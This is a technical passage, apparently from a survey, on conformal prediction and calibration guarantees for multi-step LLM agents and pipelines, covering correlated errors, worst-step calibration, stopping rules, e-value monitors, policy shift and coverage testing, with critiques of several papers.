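*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* uses a coin toss to illustrate the problem. An agent takes two steps that each succeed half the time, and it reports 50% confidence at each, which is calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 25% for the whole run. But suppose one coin toss decides both steps. If both succeed on heads, the run succeeds 50% of the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the run never succeeds. The step confidences are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which case applies.

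For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the missing quantity is the correlation ρ between their successes:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

With success rates of 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both steps succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855. Depending on ρ, it can range from 0.8 to 0.9.

Correlations between pairs of steps are not enough for longer runs, as Li's three-step cases showed earlier. The paper therefore uses the correlation ρ_k between success at step k and a clean record before it. Let p_k be the success rate at step k over all runs, R_{k−1} the share of runs with no earlier error, and q_k the success rate at step k among those clean runs. Then

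q_k − p_k = ρ_k √(p_k(1−p_k)) √((1−R_{k−1})/R_{k−1}).

The true probability of a clean run is the product of the survival factors q_k from earlier. Multiplying the p_k instead gives an error of at most the sum of the differences |q_k − p_k|.

Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time and ρ_k is 0.1. When 90% of runs are still error-free, those runs succeed at the next step only 0.7 percentage points more often than average. When only half are error-free, the difference is 2.2 points, because the error-free runs are a smaller share of the total. The same correlation therefore has a larger effect later in a run. In a typical 20-step case, the bound on the error exceeds 100% once the correlations reach about 0.13, so the bound is useful mainly for short runs or weak dependence.

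### How strongly step errors depend on each other

The same paper measured these correlations in two settings. In the first, a language model answered chains of four unrelated questions, which were either maths problems or trivia, in either one shared context or separate ones. Each of the four conditions had 150 chains. The correlation between errors was close to zero in three conditions and 0.089 (95% interval 0.023 to 0.159) for maths problems in a shared context. This is weak evidence of dependence, since one marginal result in four tests could be chance. Errors also had little opportunity to spread, because no question built on an earlier answer.

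In that fourth condition, multiplying the model's stated confidences gave an 84% chance of a fully correct chain. Multiplying its actual step accuracies gave 37%, and 42% of chains were correct. Overconfidence at single steps thus raised the estimate by 47 points, while ignoring dependence lowered it by only five. Anyone who multiplies step confidences should first check that they are accurate.

The second setting was ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out tasks in up to 50 steps and each action changes what the agent sees next. The researchers ran two models several times on each of 134 games. Comparing runs of the same game keeps differences in difficulty between games from looking like dependence between steps.

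The result depended on what counted as a correct step. If a step had to bring the agent closer to its goal, the correlation with a clean record was 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.27 for Llama-3.1-8B. If it only had to avoid moving the agent further away, the correlations were 0.035 and 0.021, and the interval for Llama-3.1-8B included zero. Nearly every step passes this lenient test, so there are few errors to correlate.

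Even weak dependence between steps has an effect that accumulates over a run. Under the lenient definition, 62% of Qwen's runs that reached step 20 had no errors up to that point, while the product of the step success rates was 49%. At step 50, the figures were 27% and 14%. These shares appear to pool all games, so part of the gap arises because some games are harder than others.

In about 60% of the runs with an error, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error. But only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's runs with an error ended in success, because recovering used up the remaining steps. Whole-run coverage counts any run with an error as a failure, which is therefore close to accurate on this task.

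### Dividing the error rate over the steps

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which sets a target error rate of α/K at each of K steps. The probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the steps' miss probabilities (the union bound), so it is at most α. This holds under any dependence between the steps.

Dividing α evenly among the steps requires many calibration runs. For 50 steps and α = 0.1, each step's prediction set may miss the true value only 0.2% of the time. The threshold for a step is then the score with rank ⌈0.998(n+1)⌉ among the n calibration runs. With fewer than 499 runs, this rank exceeds n, so the prediction set has to contain every possible answer. With exactly 499, the threshold is the largest calibration score at that step.

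Pooling the steps of all runs doesn't reduce this number. In hierarchical conformal prediction, the new run's infinite scores have a weight of 1/(n+1), and the threshold is finite only if this weight is at most 0.2%.

How cautious the union bound is depends on how errors at different steps of a run are related. With 499 runs and 50 independent steps, whole-run coverage is 0.998⁵⁰, or 90.5%, which is barely above the 90% guarantee. If the error is the same at every step of a run, coverage is 99.8%, and the sets are much larger than a 90% guarantee requires.

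### Calibrating on the worst step

The alternative is to give each run a single score:

1. For each of n calibration runs, compute the score of the true answer at every step.
2. Keep only the largest, the run's worst-step score.
3. Take the k-th smallest of these n scores as the threshold, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.
4. In a new run, use this threshold at every step.

The sets cover every step if and only if the run's worst-step score is at or below the threshold. The method is therefore ordinary split conformal prediction with runs as the data points. As with whole recordings, only the runs have to be exchangeable, not the steps within them. Nine calibration runs are enough for a 90% guarantee, but coverage then varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of nine percentage points. With 99 runs, the standard deviation falls to three points.

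A single threshold for every step works poorly when errors are much larger at some steps than at others. Suppose a car forecasts how far a pedestrian will have walked at each of the next 50 time steps. Its errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation that grows from 2 centimetres at the first step to 1 metre at the last. The largest error nearly always occurs near the end, so a threshold based on it is far too wide for the first step. Dividing each error by the typical error at that step solves this problem, provided the typical errors are estimated from data outside the calibration set.

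The table gives the half-width of the intervals at the first and last steps for large calibration sets. It covers two cases, one where a run's errors all grow in proportion to a single random number and one where the errors at different steps are independent.

| Method | Fewest calibration runs | One shared error: first step, last step | Independent errors: first step, last step |
|---|---|---|---|
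| Union bound | 499 | 6 cm, 3.1 m | 6 cm, 3.1 m |
| Worst step, unscaled | 9 | 1.6 m, 1.6 m | 2.4 m, 2.4 m |
| Worst step, scaled | 9 | 3 cm, 1.6 m | 6 cm, 3.1 m |

The scaled worst-step method gives intervals that are hardly narrower than the union bound's when the errors are independent. But its intervals are about half as wide as the union bound's when the errors are strongly dependent, because the errors also occur together in the calibration runs.

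*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes similar trade-offs in earlier conformal work on motion forecasting and planning. Some methods gave guarantees that held only on average over the time steps. Others used union bounds and either were too conservative or needed extra calibration data to be less conservative.

No calibration method can make an unreliable model dependable over long runs. If a model gives the right answer zero probability in 1% of steps, independently across steps, about 39% of 50-step runs contain such a step. Covering every step in 90% of runs then requires prediction sets that contain every possible answer.

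If one miss per run is tolerable, a developer can instead calibrate on the second-largest score in each run. This guarantees that at least 90% of runs have at most one miss.

### Robots that ask for help

Ren and colleagues applied worst-step calibration to robots that use a language model to plan. Their system, KnowNo, has the model write four candidate actions for the next step and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each option. For each calibration task, the researchers label the correct option at every step and record the lowest probability the model assigned to a correct option.

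Suppose calibration gives a cut-off of 15%. At each step, the robot keeps all options with a probability of at least 15%. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. If the model gives 50% to the plastic bowl and 40% to the metal one, both remain, and the robot asks a human to choose.

The guarantee holds even though the robot's actions affect what it sees next. The calibration runs contain the situations that arise when every earlier step was correct. A new task stays within such situations as long as each set contains the correct option and the human picks it when asked. The first miss can lead to a different kind of situation, but by then the run already counts as a failure. The calibration data also remain valid if the developers change the cut-off, because the situations in them depend on the correct actions and not on what the robot would have chosen.

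This argument holds only if each step has a single correct option, although Ren and colleagues extend the method to steps with several acceptable options. The human must also always answer correctly, the text description must contain all relevant objects, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen action.

In the main multi-step test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. Over 50 trials, the plan was correct in 76% and the robot completed the task in 74%. Without help, those rates were 41% and 38%. The result is consistent with the guarantee but doesn't test it closely, since a success rate over 50 trials has a standard deviation of about six points.

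With KnowNo, the robot asked for help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials, so few trials ran without a human. With a simpler method, which adds options from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a limit, the robot produced correct plans at the same rate but asked for help in 72% of steps and in every trial.

Ren and colleagues also wanted a guarantee that held for their particular calibration set. To get it with 99% confidence from 400 calibration examples, they calibrated for a higher success rate than they promised. By a normal approximation, promising 75% success requires calibrating for nearly 80%. Labelling 400 multi-step examples took about four hours.

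### Pipelines whose stages do different jobs

The same idea works when each step is a different model. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies it to a pipeline that finds names in a sentence, links each name to a knowledge-base entry and assigns it a type, such as person or organisation. It takes the largest score over the three stages and calibrates one threshold for all of them. Kotte presents this reduction as new, but KnowNo uses the same construction when it takes the lowest probability over the steps of a run.

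The theorem is sound, but the reported results are hard to interpret. With a 90% target, Kotte reports whole-run coverage of 96.4% for PASC, 93.4% for the union bound and 86.5% for separate 90% thresholds. The average set size is 1.083 for all three methods. With an 80% target, PASC's coverage is only 76.6%, compared with 88.7% for the union bound.

One problem is that the theorem requires the score of the correct answer, but the formulas for the experiment use the probability of the answer the model predicted. Under those formulas, a sentence counts as "covered" when every stage was confident, even if its labels are wrong, so the coverage figures would be acceptance rates.

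The calibration and test sentences also seem to differ. With a 95% target for the first stage alone, coverage on the test sentences was 90.6%. When Kotte pooled the two sets and split them at random 200 times, coverage averaged 95.0% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. A random split restores exchangeability by construction, though Kotte takes the 95.0% as confirmation that the method is valid. The gap between 90.6% and 95.0% suggests the original sets were not exchangeable, which could also explain the shortfall at the 80% target.

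PASC also shows why the stages' scores need a common scale. The last stage's scores cluster near 0.01 and 0.77. If this raises the shared threshold to 0.77, the first stage must keep every label with a probability of at least 23%, even if it is usually far more certain. Replacing each score with its rank among that stage's scores on separate data would make the stages comparable.

### Stages that nobody can recalibrate together

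Worst-step calibration needs the scores of all stages on the same runs. A company that buys two models from different vendors may get only a log of whether each one's prediction set contained the truth. Li studied what one can prove from such a log about stages that are already trained and calibrated.

For two stages with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the probability of at least one miss is exactly p₁ + p₂ − q, where q is the probability that both miss. The union bound leaves out q. An auditor can include it safely by computing upper confidence limits for p₁ and p₂ and a lower confidence limit for q from labelled runs, then adding the first two and subtracting the third.

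With more than two stages, subtracting the overlap of every pair from the sum of the miss rates can give too low an estimate. If three stages each miss 5% of the time and always miss together, the miss rates sum to 15% and so do the three overlaps. The estimate is then zero, although 5% of runs have a miss. Li uses an older result that allows subtracting only the overlaps along a tree, a set of pairs that connects all stages without forming a loop. In this example the tree has two pairs, so the bound is 15% minus 10%, which is exactly 5%.

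Li tested the two-stage case on intrusion detection. A language model first sorts network traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack, and then names one of four variants of the attack. Li used six open models and two datasets, and set a coverage target of 95% for each stage and therefore 90% for the whole run. Whole-run coverage averaged 92.7% over the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the lowest was 89.4%.

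Nearly all prediction sets contained one label or none. In a separate test, the second-stage models chose the right variant in at least 99.9% of cases, so many misses may be correct answers whose probability fell below the threshold. Adding the most likely label to every empty set could only raise coverage.

### Correlation created by the labels

In an earlier version of the study, the average correlation between the two stages' misses was 0.78. Li then found that the second stage's label was another name for the first stage's category in all 20,958 samples. If the first set leaves out the true category and the second set contains only variants of categories in the first, the second set must also miss the true variant. The nested labels create correlation regardless of what the model has learned. With miss rates of 5% for the category and 8% for the variant, nesting alone produces a correlation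 of 0.78.

The overlap in such a pipeline makes the union bound too cautious, but we can infer little from it about pipelines in which each stage does a different task. After Li replaced the second task with identifying attack variants, the average correlation fell to 0.30. The correlation was close to zero for denial-of-service attacks and between 0.15 and 0.78 for probes, which scan a network for weaknesses.

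Li also combined the first stage of one model with the second stage of another. For probes, the correlation between misses at the two stages was 0.51 whether the models were the same or different, and it vanished when Li shuffled the samples between stages. The misses therefore coincide because some samples are hard for every model, so using a different model for each stage would not make the misses independent.

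### What the audit gained

If the auditor sees both stages' results on the same runs, the tightest method is to count the runs with at least one miss and compute a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on their rate. This limit averaged 8.6%, which is 13.7% lower than the union bound's 10%. Combining separate limits for the two miss rates and their overlap gave about 9.9%, only 0.6% lower than the union bound, because each of the three limits adds its own safety margin.

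The size of the audit determined whether there was any gain. These figures come from 3,500 test samples per split for one dataset and 1,376 for the other. With 397 and 109 samples instead, the direct limit averaged 12.4%, which was worse than the union bound. If both stages miss in 0.1% of runs, an auditor needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case.

Dependence accounts for less than half of the difference between the 10% error target and the actual miss rate. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the two stages missed 4.1% and 4.4% of the time, below the 5% permitted for each. Those rates add up to 8.4%, but only 7.3% of runs had a miss because some runs missed at both stages.

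The audit also provides more than this comparison suggests, because it bounds the miss rates of the particular calibrated pipelines with 95% confidence, whereas the union bound's 10% is an average over calibration sets. However, Li treats the network samples as independent. One attack tool can produce thousands of similar connections, so the effective sample size may be far below 3,500, and the limits may not hold for a new attack.

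### When shared misses help and when they hurt

As in the camera example, shared misses help when a single miss ruins a run, but hurt in a redundant system, which fails only if all its parts fail. Li's results for probes show both effects. Each of the two stages missed about 3.4% of the time on average. At least one missed in 4.8% of runs, compared with about 6.7% if the misses had been independent, but both missed in about 2.0% of runs, compared with 0.1% under independence. If the stages were two detectors watching for the same intruder, and either could raise the alarm, this dependence would make a complete failure roughly 17 times as likely as it would be under independence.

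### Moving the pipeline to another network

None of these whole-run guarantees holds if new runs differ in kind from the calibration runs. Li applied first-stage models calibrated on one dataset to the other without changing their thresholds. Li could not test the second stage this way because its attack variants differ between the datasets. For each of the 12 combinations, the prediction sets missed the truth in all 2,000 test samples, so whole-run coverage would have been zero however good the second stage was.

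Two of the models still ranked the correct category first in 77% to 78% of samples from the new network. But their nearly certain predictions on familiar traffic had made their thresholds so strict that even correct answers no longer qualified.

An operator could see this failure without labels, because in every combination at least 96% of the prediction sets were empty. A system that fills empty sets with the most likely label should still record how often it does so, or the operator will lose this warning.

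## Agents that choose when to stop and what they see next

In the intrusion-detection test, coverage collapsed because the models were moved to another network. An agent can cause a similar change in its inputs, because its actions determine what it reads next. It also decides when to stop, so the answer that counts comes at different turns in different runs.

### Coverage at the turn where the agent stops

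Suppose an agent answers questions by searching documents for up to five turns. It forms a prediction set after each turn and stops as soon as the set holds a single answer. At each turn, the set holds a single wrong answer for 10% of questions, only the correct answer for 20%, and several answers including the correct one for 70%, independently of the other turns. Coverage at each fixed turn is therefore 90%.

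But the agent stops early only when its set contains a single answer, and a third of those sets are wrong. It reaches a single-answer set within five turns for 83% of questions, so its final set is wrong for about 28% of questions, and coverage when it stops is 72%.

Worst-step scores solve this problem, because sets that cover all five turns also cover the one where the agent stops. These sets are larger than necessary, since they also cover turns that don't matter. The team can get smaller sets by fixing the stopping rule first, for example "stop when two searches in a row give the same top answer". It runs this rule on the calibration questions and uses each run's score at its stopping turn. That gives one score per run, so the standard proof applies. This method doesn't work for "stop when the set holds one answer", because changing the threshold changes where the runs stop, which changes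 the scores used to set the threshold.

### MiCP: an error budget for each turn

*Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the stopping rule and the prediction set together. Its method, MiCP, has the model answer the question 15 times at each turn and groups answers with the same meaning. MiCP treats the model as more confident when the answers form one large group than when they split into many small ones.

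1. Calibrate a relevance cut-off that keeps about 90% of the useful documents the search can find.
2. Divide the target error rate α into budgets α_t, one per turn. A grid search on separate questions picks the division.
3. At each turn, take the calibration questions that are still running and whose correct answer hasn't come up yet. Set the stopping threshold so that only a share α_t of them would stop.
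4. For the calibration questions whose correct answer came up before the stop, record the largest share of the samples it received at any turn. Set a cut-off that only a share α of these values fall below.
5. For a new question, stop at the first turn that passes its threshold, and return every answer above the cut-off from all turns so far. If no turn passes, also add the label "Can't Answer".

The budgets must satisfy Σ(1−c_t)α_t ≤ (1−c)α, where c_t is the share of questions still running that the model can answer by turn t, and c is the share for which the correct answer comes up at some turn. If c is 70% and α is 10%, stopping too soon may account for at most three percentage points of error. The other seven are for correct answers that came up but fell below the cut-off.

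The set is guaranteed, with probability at least 1−α, to contain the correct answer if it comes up at any turn, and "Can't Answer" if it never does. "Can't Answer" therefore counts as a hit for questions whose correct answer never comes up. If the correct answer comes up for 70% of questions (c = 70%), a 90% guarantee allows sets that contain it for only 60% of questions.

The proof also treats the stopping thresholds as fixed, although they come from the same questions as the cut-off in step 4. Calibration questions, unlike new questions, therefore influence the thresholds that decide where they stop. The effect is probably small with 300 calibration questions, and a further data split would remove it. Anyone implementing MiCP also has to resolve an inconsistency in its formulas. The stopping thresholds are calibrated on entropy (how widely the answers spread) but compared at run time with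 the share of the largest group.

Zhou and colleagues tested three models on five question-answering datasets, with a maximum of three turns. On one dataset they also tested a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Coverage reached the target in nearly all settings. Averaged over the 18 combinations of model and task, the agent used 2.6 turns instead of three, a modest saving. With early stopping, its answer sets were smaller in 12 combinations and larger in five. On MuSiQue, where questions require facts from several documents, Qwen3.5-9B's sets held 43 answers on average, too many for most uses.

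### Acting or deferring during a debate

Some systems need a single answer and a rule for when to hand over to a human. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) let three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system finds the calibration debates most similar to the current one at that round and uses them to compute a lower bound on the chance that the current answer is right. It gives that answer as soon as the bound is high enough. If the bound is still too low after the last round, it defers to a human.

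A union bound over the four rounds and three neighbourhood sizes keeps the bound valid wherever the debate stops. With 512 similar debates, this increases the safety margin for sampling error only slightly, from 5.9 percentage points for a single round and size to 7.6. The rounds of one debate may depend on each other in any way, but the method also requires that the chance of a correct answer not vary too much among similar debates, and that the summary used to compare debates not leave out a known reason for doubt.

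The margin limits what the system can guarantee. Even if all 512 similar debates ended correctly, the bound would be at most 92.4%. With the paper's allowances for other errors, the system can act only if the user allows wrong actions on about 12.7% of questions or more. On the ARC-Challenge dataset, accepting every final answer gives only about 5% errors, but under a 5% limit the system would always defer. On the datasets where it did act, its rate of wrong actions was 9% to 12% of the permitted rate.

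### Monitoring with e-values

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and it stays valid however often someone checks it. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) defines it as a non-negative process that starts at 1 and, if the hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 at every stopping time. It works like the capital of a gambler whose bets are fair or unfavourable under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, Ville's inequality implies that the process has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α.

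A monitor for an agent can test the hypothesis that the current run will succeed. Suppose a second model, the verifier, checks each step and marks 10% of steps as bad in successful runs and 40% in failed ones, independently across steps. Each bad mark multiplies the capital by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each good mark multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. The bet is fair because the expected factor in a successful run is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. With α = 0.1, the alarm sounds when the capital reaches 10, which happens, for example, if the first two marks are bad. An alarm that sounded at the first bad mark would stop 88% of successful 20-step runs.

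When marks are dependent, the factor at each step should be the new mark's probability in failed runs, given all earlier marks, divided by its probability in successful runs, given the same marks. If the verifier just repeated its first mark, the second and third factors should be 1, because three bad marks would contain no more evidence than one. Treating the marks as independent would instead give 4³ = 64 in 10% of successful runs, above the limit of 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate.

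Nobody knows these probabilities for a real agent. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) estimates the ratio with a simple classifier for each step, so Ville's inequality no longer applies exactly. It therefore chooses the alarm threshold from the highest estimated ratio in each successful calibration run. With probability at least 1−δ over calibration sets, the alarm stops at most a fraction α of successful runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) also notes that estimating the ratio weakens the exact anytime guarantee.

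The guarantee now comes from calibrating on whole runs and would hold for any score. The ratio helps detect failures sooner. The new runs must also be similar in length to the calibration runs, whereas an exact e-process would remain valid for a run of any length. With the paper's way of splitting the error, a 10% false-alarm rate requires at least 49 successful calibration runs, and a 1% rate requires at least 765.

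On HotpotQA, with false alarms limited to 40% of successful runs, E-valuator caught 78% of failed runs and stopped 31% of successful ones. The same threshold procedure applied directly to the verifier's scores caught only 36% of failed runs. An alarm based on a variant of Ville's inequality stopped 41% of successful runs, slightly above the limit, probably because of errors in the estimated ratios. On the MATH dataset, stopping runs early saved 16% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%.

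*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) uses an e-process to decide when a model has generated enough text. It restarts the process when the text's statistics drift, and gives the j-th segment a share 6/(π²j²) of the error budget. These shares (61%, 15%, 7% and so on) never total more than the full budget, however many segments there are. The certificate applies to a score for the information gained, which may not reflect whether the answer is right.

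### How asking for help changes later inputs

An alarm that only ends a run doesn't affect anything that came before it, so runs recorded without the alarm are still valid for calibration. This no longer holds if the system responds to the alarm by asking a human or retrying a step.

Suppose a travel-booking agent first chooses an itinerary and then fills in a booking page. For 25% of requests, its first prediction set holds several itineraries. During calibration, the agent asked the customer in a randomly chosen fifth of these cases and otherwise booked a direct flight. Customers who are asked always pick a trip with several stops, which has a complex booking page, so 5% of the pages in the calibration data are complex. The prediction sets at the second step contain the correct entry on 93% of simple pages and 33% of complex ones, or 90% overall.

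The developers now make the agent ask whenever the first set contains several itineraries. The share of complex pages rises from 5% to 25%, and coverage at the second step falls to 78%, even though neither the model nor the customers have changed.

Recalibrating on new runs restores coverage for those runs. But if both steps share a threshold, the higher threshold from recalibration makes more of the first step's sets large, so the agent asks more often and the pages it sees change again. Ren and colleagues' robots avoid this feedback loop because their calibration runs follow the correct actions.

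Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the same circular dependence for a car and a pedestrian. The car's safety distance depends on how well it predicts the pedestrian, but the pedestrian reacts to how the car drives. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate the distance in rounds, each time using runs recorded with the latest distance. They prove that the rounds converge if a change in the distance leads to a smaller change in the next one. If each change is half the previous one, a change of 40 centimetres shrinks to about one centimetre after five rounds. The guarantee applies to the final distance, not to the distances used in earlier rounds.

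Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a guarantee for every round by adding a margin for how far the planned change in driving could alter the pedestrian's path. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies a similar correction to other controllers. The margin requires a limit on how strongly the surroundings react. Such a limit is plausible for a pedestrian's movement but hard to justify for a website or a customer. The first policy must also be known to be safe, and a 90% guarantee at 99% confidence requires at least 231 new runs per round.

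### Weighting by action probabilities

If the developers know how the agent's behaviour has changed, they can reweight old runs instead of recording new ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration score by the ratio of its input's probability in use to its probability during calibration. In the booking example, the new agent always asks in an ambiguous case, while the old one asked with probability 0.2. Ambiguous runs therefore get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 if the old agent asked and 0 if it didn't. All other runs get a weight of 1. Complex pages then carry 25% of the weight, as they should. However, the 1,000 weighted calibration runs are only as informative as about 500 unweighted ones. If the old agent had never asked, reweighting could not help, because its runs would contain no information about what happens after asking.

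The weight of a long run is the product of the probability ratios of all its actions. If each step's ratio independently cuts the effective sample size by 9%, 1,000 runs of 50 steps have an effective sample size of less than nine.

These weights assume that the new policy, meaning the agent's rule for choosing actions, doesn't depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) covers the case in which it does, such as when a model proposes new proteins after learning from earlier measurements, provided the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the idea to many rounds. Each order in which the data could have arrived has a probability under the agent's successive policies. A data point's weight is the share of the total probability that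 belongs to orders in which that point comes last. Twenty points can arrive in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so practical versions approximate the weights.

Even correct weights don't allow developers to pick whichever policy looks safest. If ten policies all have a true risk of 12%, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of two points, at least one looks safer than 10% with probability 82%. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, therefore make the choice part of the calibration:

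1. Start from a policy known to be safe and an optimised one. Cap the probability of each action at β times its probability under the safe policy, and rescale.
2. Increase β from a small value. For each β, estimate the risk from the weighted calibration data, with the worst possible loss for the new case.
3. Keep the last β before the estimate first exceeds α.

The expected loss is at most α + max(α, B−α)·ε, where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures the relative change in the chosen β when one data point is replaced. For α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 14.5%. The bound holds for finite samples, but only with the exact weights, and the experiments use approximate ones. In a simulated design task, more than 80% of the uncontrolled agent's proposals became infeasible, and the method kept this rate under control.

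*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, November 2026) replaces the average guarantee with one that limits how often the chosen policy exceeds the permitted risk. The method adds the same margin to every candidate policy's estimated risk, large enough to cover the worst underestimate among them. The guarantee is asymptotic, and the analysis assumes that each new context is drawn independently. That assumption suits separate customer requests but not the steps of a single run, where each action affects the next context.

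All these methods need the probability of every action under the old and new policies. A team that uses a model through a provider's interface may see only the text the model produces. Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating the ratios of these probabilities instead, but the result then depends on how accurate the estimates are.

### Training the policy and the threshold together

Some developers let the policy and the threshold change together during training. In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) train a small network to coordinate a cheap language model and an expensive one. In each of up to four rounds, the network can accept either model's answer or continue. It follows every option whose probability is at least the threshold κ, and the answers it collects form the prediction set.

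Training updates κ after each question, as in the online methods described earlier. If the questions are independent and the policy converges, coverage approaches the target. For arbitrary questions, there is a long-run bound on coverage. Neither result guarantees coverage for the trained agent on its next question.

That guarantee comes from a separate final step, in which the researchers freeze the policy and choose κ on 200 new questions. Lowering κ can only add options, so each question has a highest κ at which its set still contains the answer. This value is an ordinary score, one per question, so the standard finite-sample proof applies. As with MiCP, a question also counts as covered if none of the available answers is correct.

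On HotpotQA, with LLaMA-2-7B as the cheap model, the method cost 6.6 cents in total for the test questions at 90.2% coverage, compared with 7.5 cents at 89.7% for the best comparable method. The difference in coverage means little, because measured coverage has a standard deviation of about three points with 200 calibration and 200 test questions.

*CAS* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal methods mainly to improve training. Its search agent is trained by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. An adaptive threshold marks runs whose final answer the model considers unlikely, and these runs count half as much in training. Because the formulas score the agent's own answer rather than the correct one, the threshold update appears to hold the share of low-confidence runs near 25%, but this does not limit the share of wrong answers.

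*CAS* also claims a finite-sample guarantee that the retrieved documents include the needed one for at least 80% of queries. The calibration queries came from another language model that split up complex questions, whereas the trained agent writes its own queries, so the two sets may not be exchangeable. The 239 queries also came from only 150 questions, so the stated margin of 2.6 points is probably too small. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 46.4%, compared with 40.0% for the method *CAS* builds on, which is good evidence for the training method but doesn't test coverage.

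### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Dependence within a run isn't a problem if the analysis starts after the run ends. In *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) look for the decisive error in a failed run, defined as the earliest error the agents couldn't recover from. Each data point is a whole failed run with one labelled step, and the threshold can't influence a run that is already over. If failed runs are exchangeable, the standard proof gives coverage between 1−α and 1−α+1/(n+1), assuming no ties.

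The prediction set should be an unbroken stretch of steps, so that developers know where to restart. Suppose a judge model estimates the probability that each step of an eight-step run is the decisive error, giving 2%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 20%, 8%, 3% and 2%, and calibration gives a threshold of 90%. The longest stretch ending at step 8 with a total of at most 90% is steps 4 to 8, and the longest starting at step 1 is steps 1 to 5. The prediction set is their overlap, steps 4 and 5. To calibrate, the method computes two sums for each labelled run, one from the first step through the true error and one from the true error through the last step, and records the larger.

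The system can then return to the state before step 4 and try again. If the second attempt also fails, the original guarantee doesn't cover that failure, because the calibration set contains only first attempts. The method also assumes a single decisive error, so it doesn't suit failures that build up from many small errors.

### What to recalibrate after a change

Whether old runs remain usable depends on whether the change could have altered what happened in them.

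| What changes | Are the old runs still usable? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier or the score | Yes | Rescore the stored runs and recompute the threshold |
| A rule that only ends runs earlier | Yes, if the stored runs continued to the end | Apply the rule to the stored runs and recompute |
| The rule for asking for help | Only with weights, and only if the old agent sometimes took the new actions | Reweight, or record new runs |
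| The model or its prompt | In principle with weights, but rarely in practice for long runs | Record and label new runs |
| A tool or a website | No, because the probabilities of its new responses are unknown | Record and label new runs |

A new target error rate belongs in the first row if the threshold affects only what the system reports, and in the third row if the threshold affects what the agent does. Developers who store complete runs with the action probabilities, instead of only the scores, may not need to record new runs for the first three kinds of change.

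## Testing coverage on dependent data

Suppose a team tests its camera system on a new stretch of video, and the intervals cover 85% of frames instead of the promised 90%. The guarantee may be broken, or the test video may contain more difficult scenes than usual. To tell which, the team needs to know how much realized coverage varies when the guarantee holds.

### The standard error of realized coverage

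Zhai and colleagues worked out this variation for split conformal prediction with n calibration scores followed directly by m test scores. They assume that the series is stationary, that the model was trained on separate data, and that the dependence between hits and misses fades quickly enough. For large n and m, realized coverage is then approximately normal around 1−α, with standard error

SE = σ√(1/n + 1/m).

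The 1/m term reflects random variation in the test window, and the 1/n term reflects random variation in the calibration set, which shifts the threshold. A longer test therefore can't bring the standard error below σ/√n. A team can drop the 1/n term if it only wants to know whether its present threshold covers 90% of future frames, but this is a stricter requirement than the marginal guarantee.

To define σ², let I_t be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss at time t, with the threshold at its ideal value. Then σ² is the sum of the covariances between I_0 and I_h over all lags h, negative, zero and positive. For independent scores, only lag zero contributes, so σ² is α(1−α), or 0.09 for a 90% target. If misses cluster, the other lags increase σ².

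Nobody knows σ in advance, but we can estimate it from the calibration set:

1. Mark each calibration score as a hit or a miss, using the threshold.
2. Cut the calibration set into B blocks of ℓ consecutive scores. Zhai and colleagues use a length of about n^(2/3).
3. Compute the coverage in each block.
4. Take the mean squared deviation of these B coverages from their average, and multiply it by ℓ. The result estimates σ².
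5. Divide the observed deviation from 1−α by the standard error. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, reject if the absolute value exceeds 1.96.

This works because a block much longer than a typical run of misses contains whole runs, so clustering shows up in the differences between blocks. When the number of blocks, B, is small, the estimate is uncertain, so the cut-off should be √(B/(B−1)) times the corresponding value of Student's t distribution with B−1 degrees of freedom.

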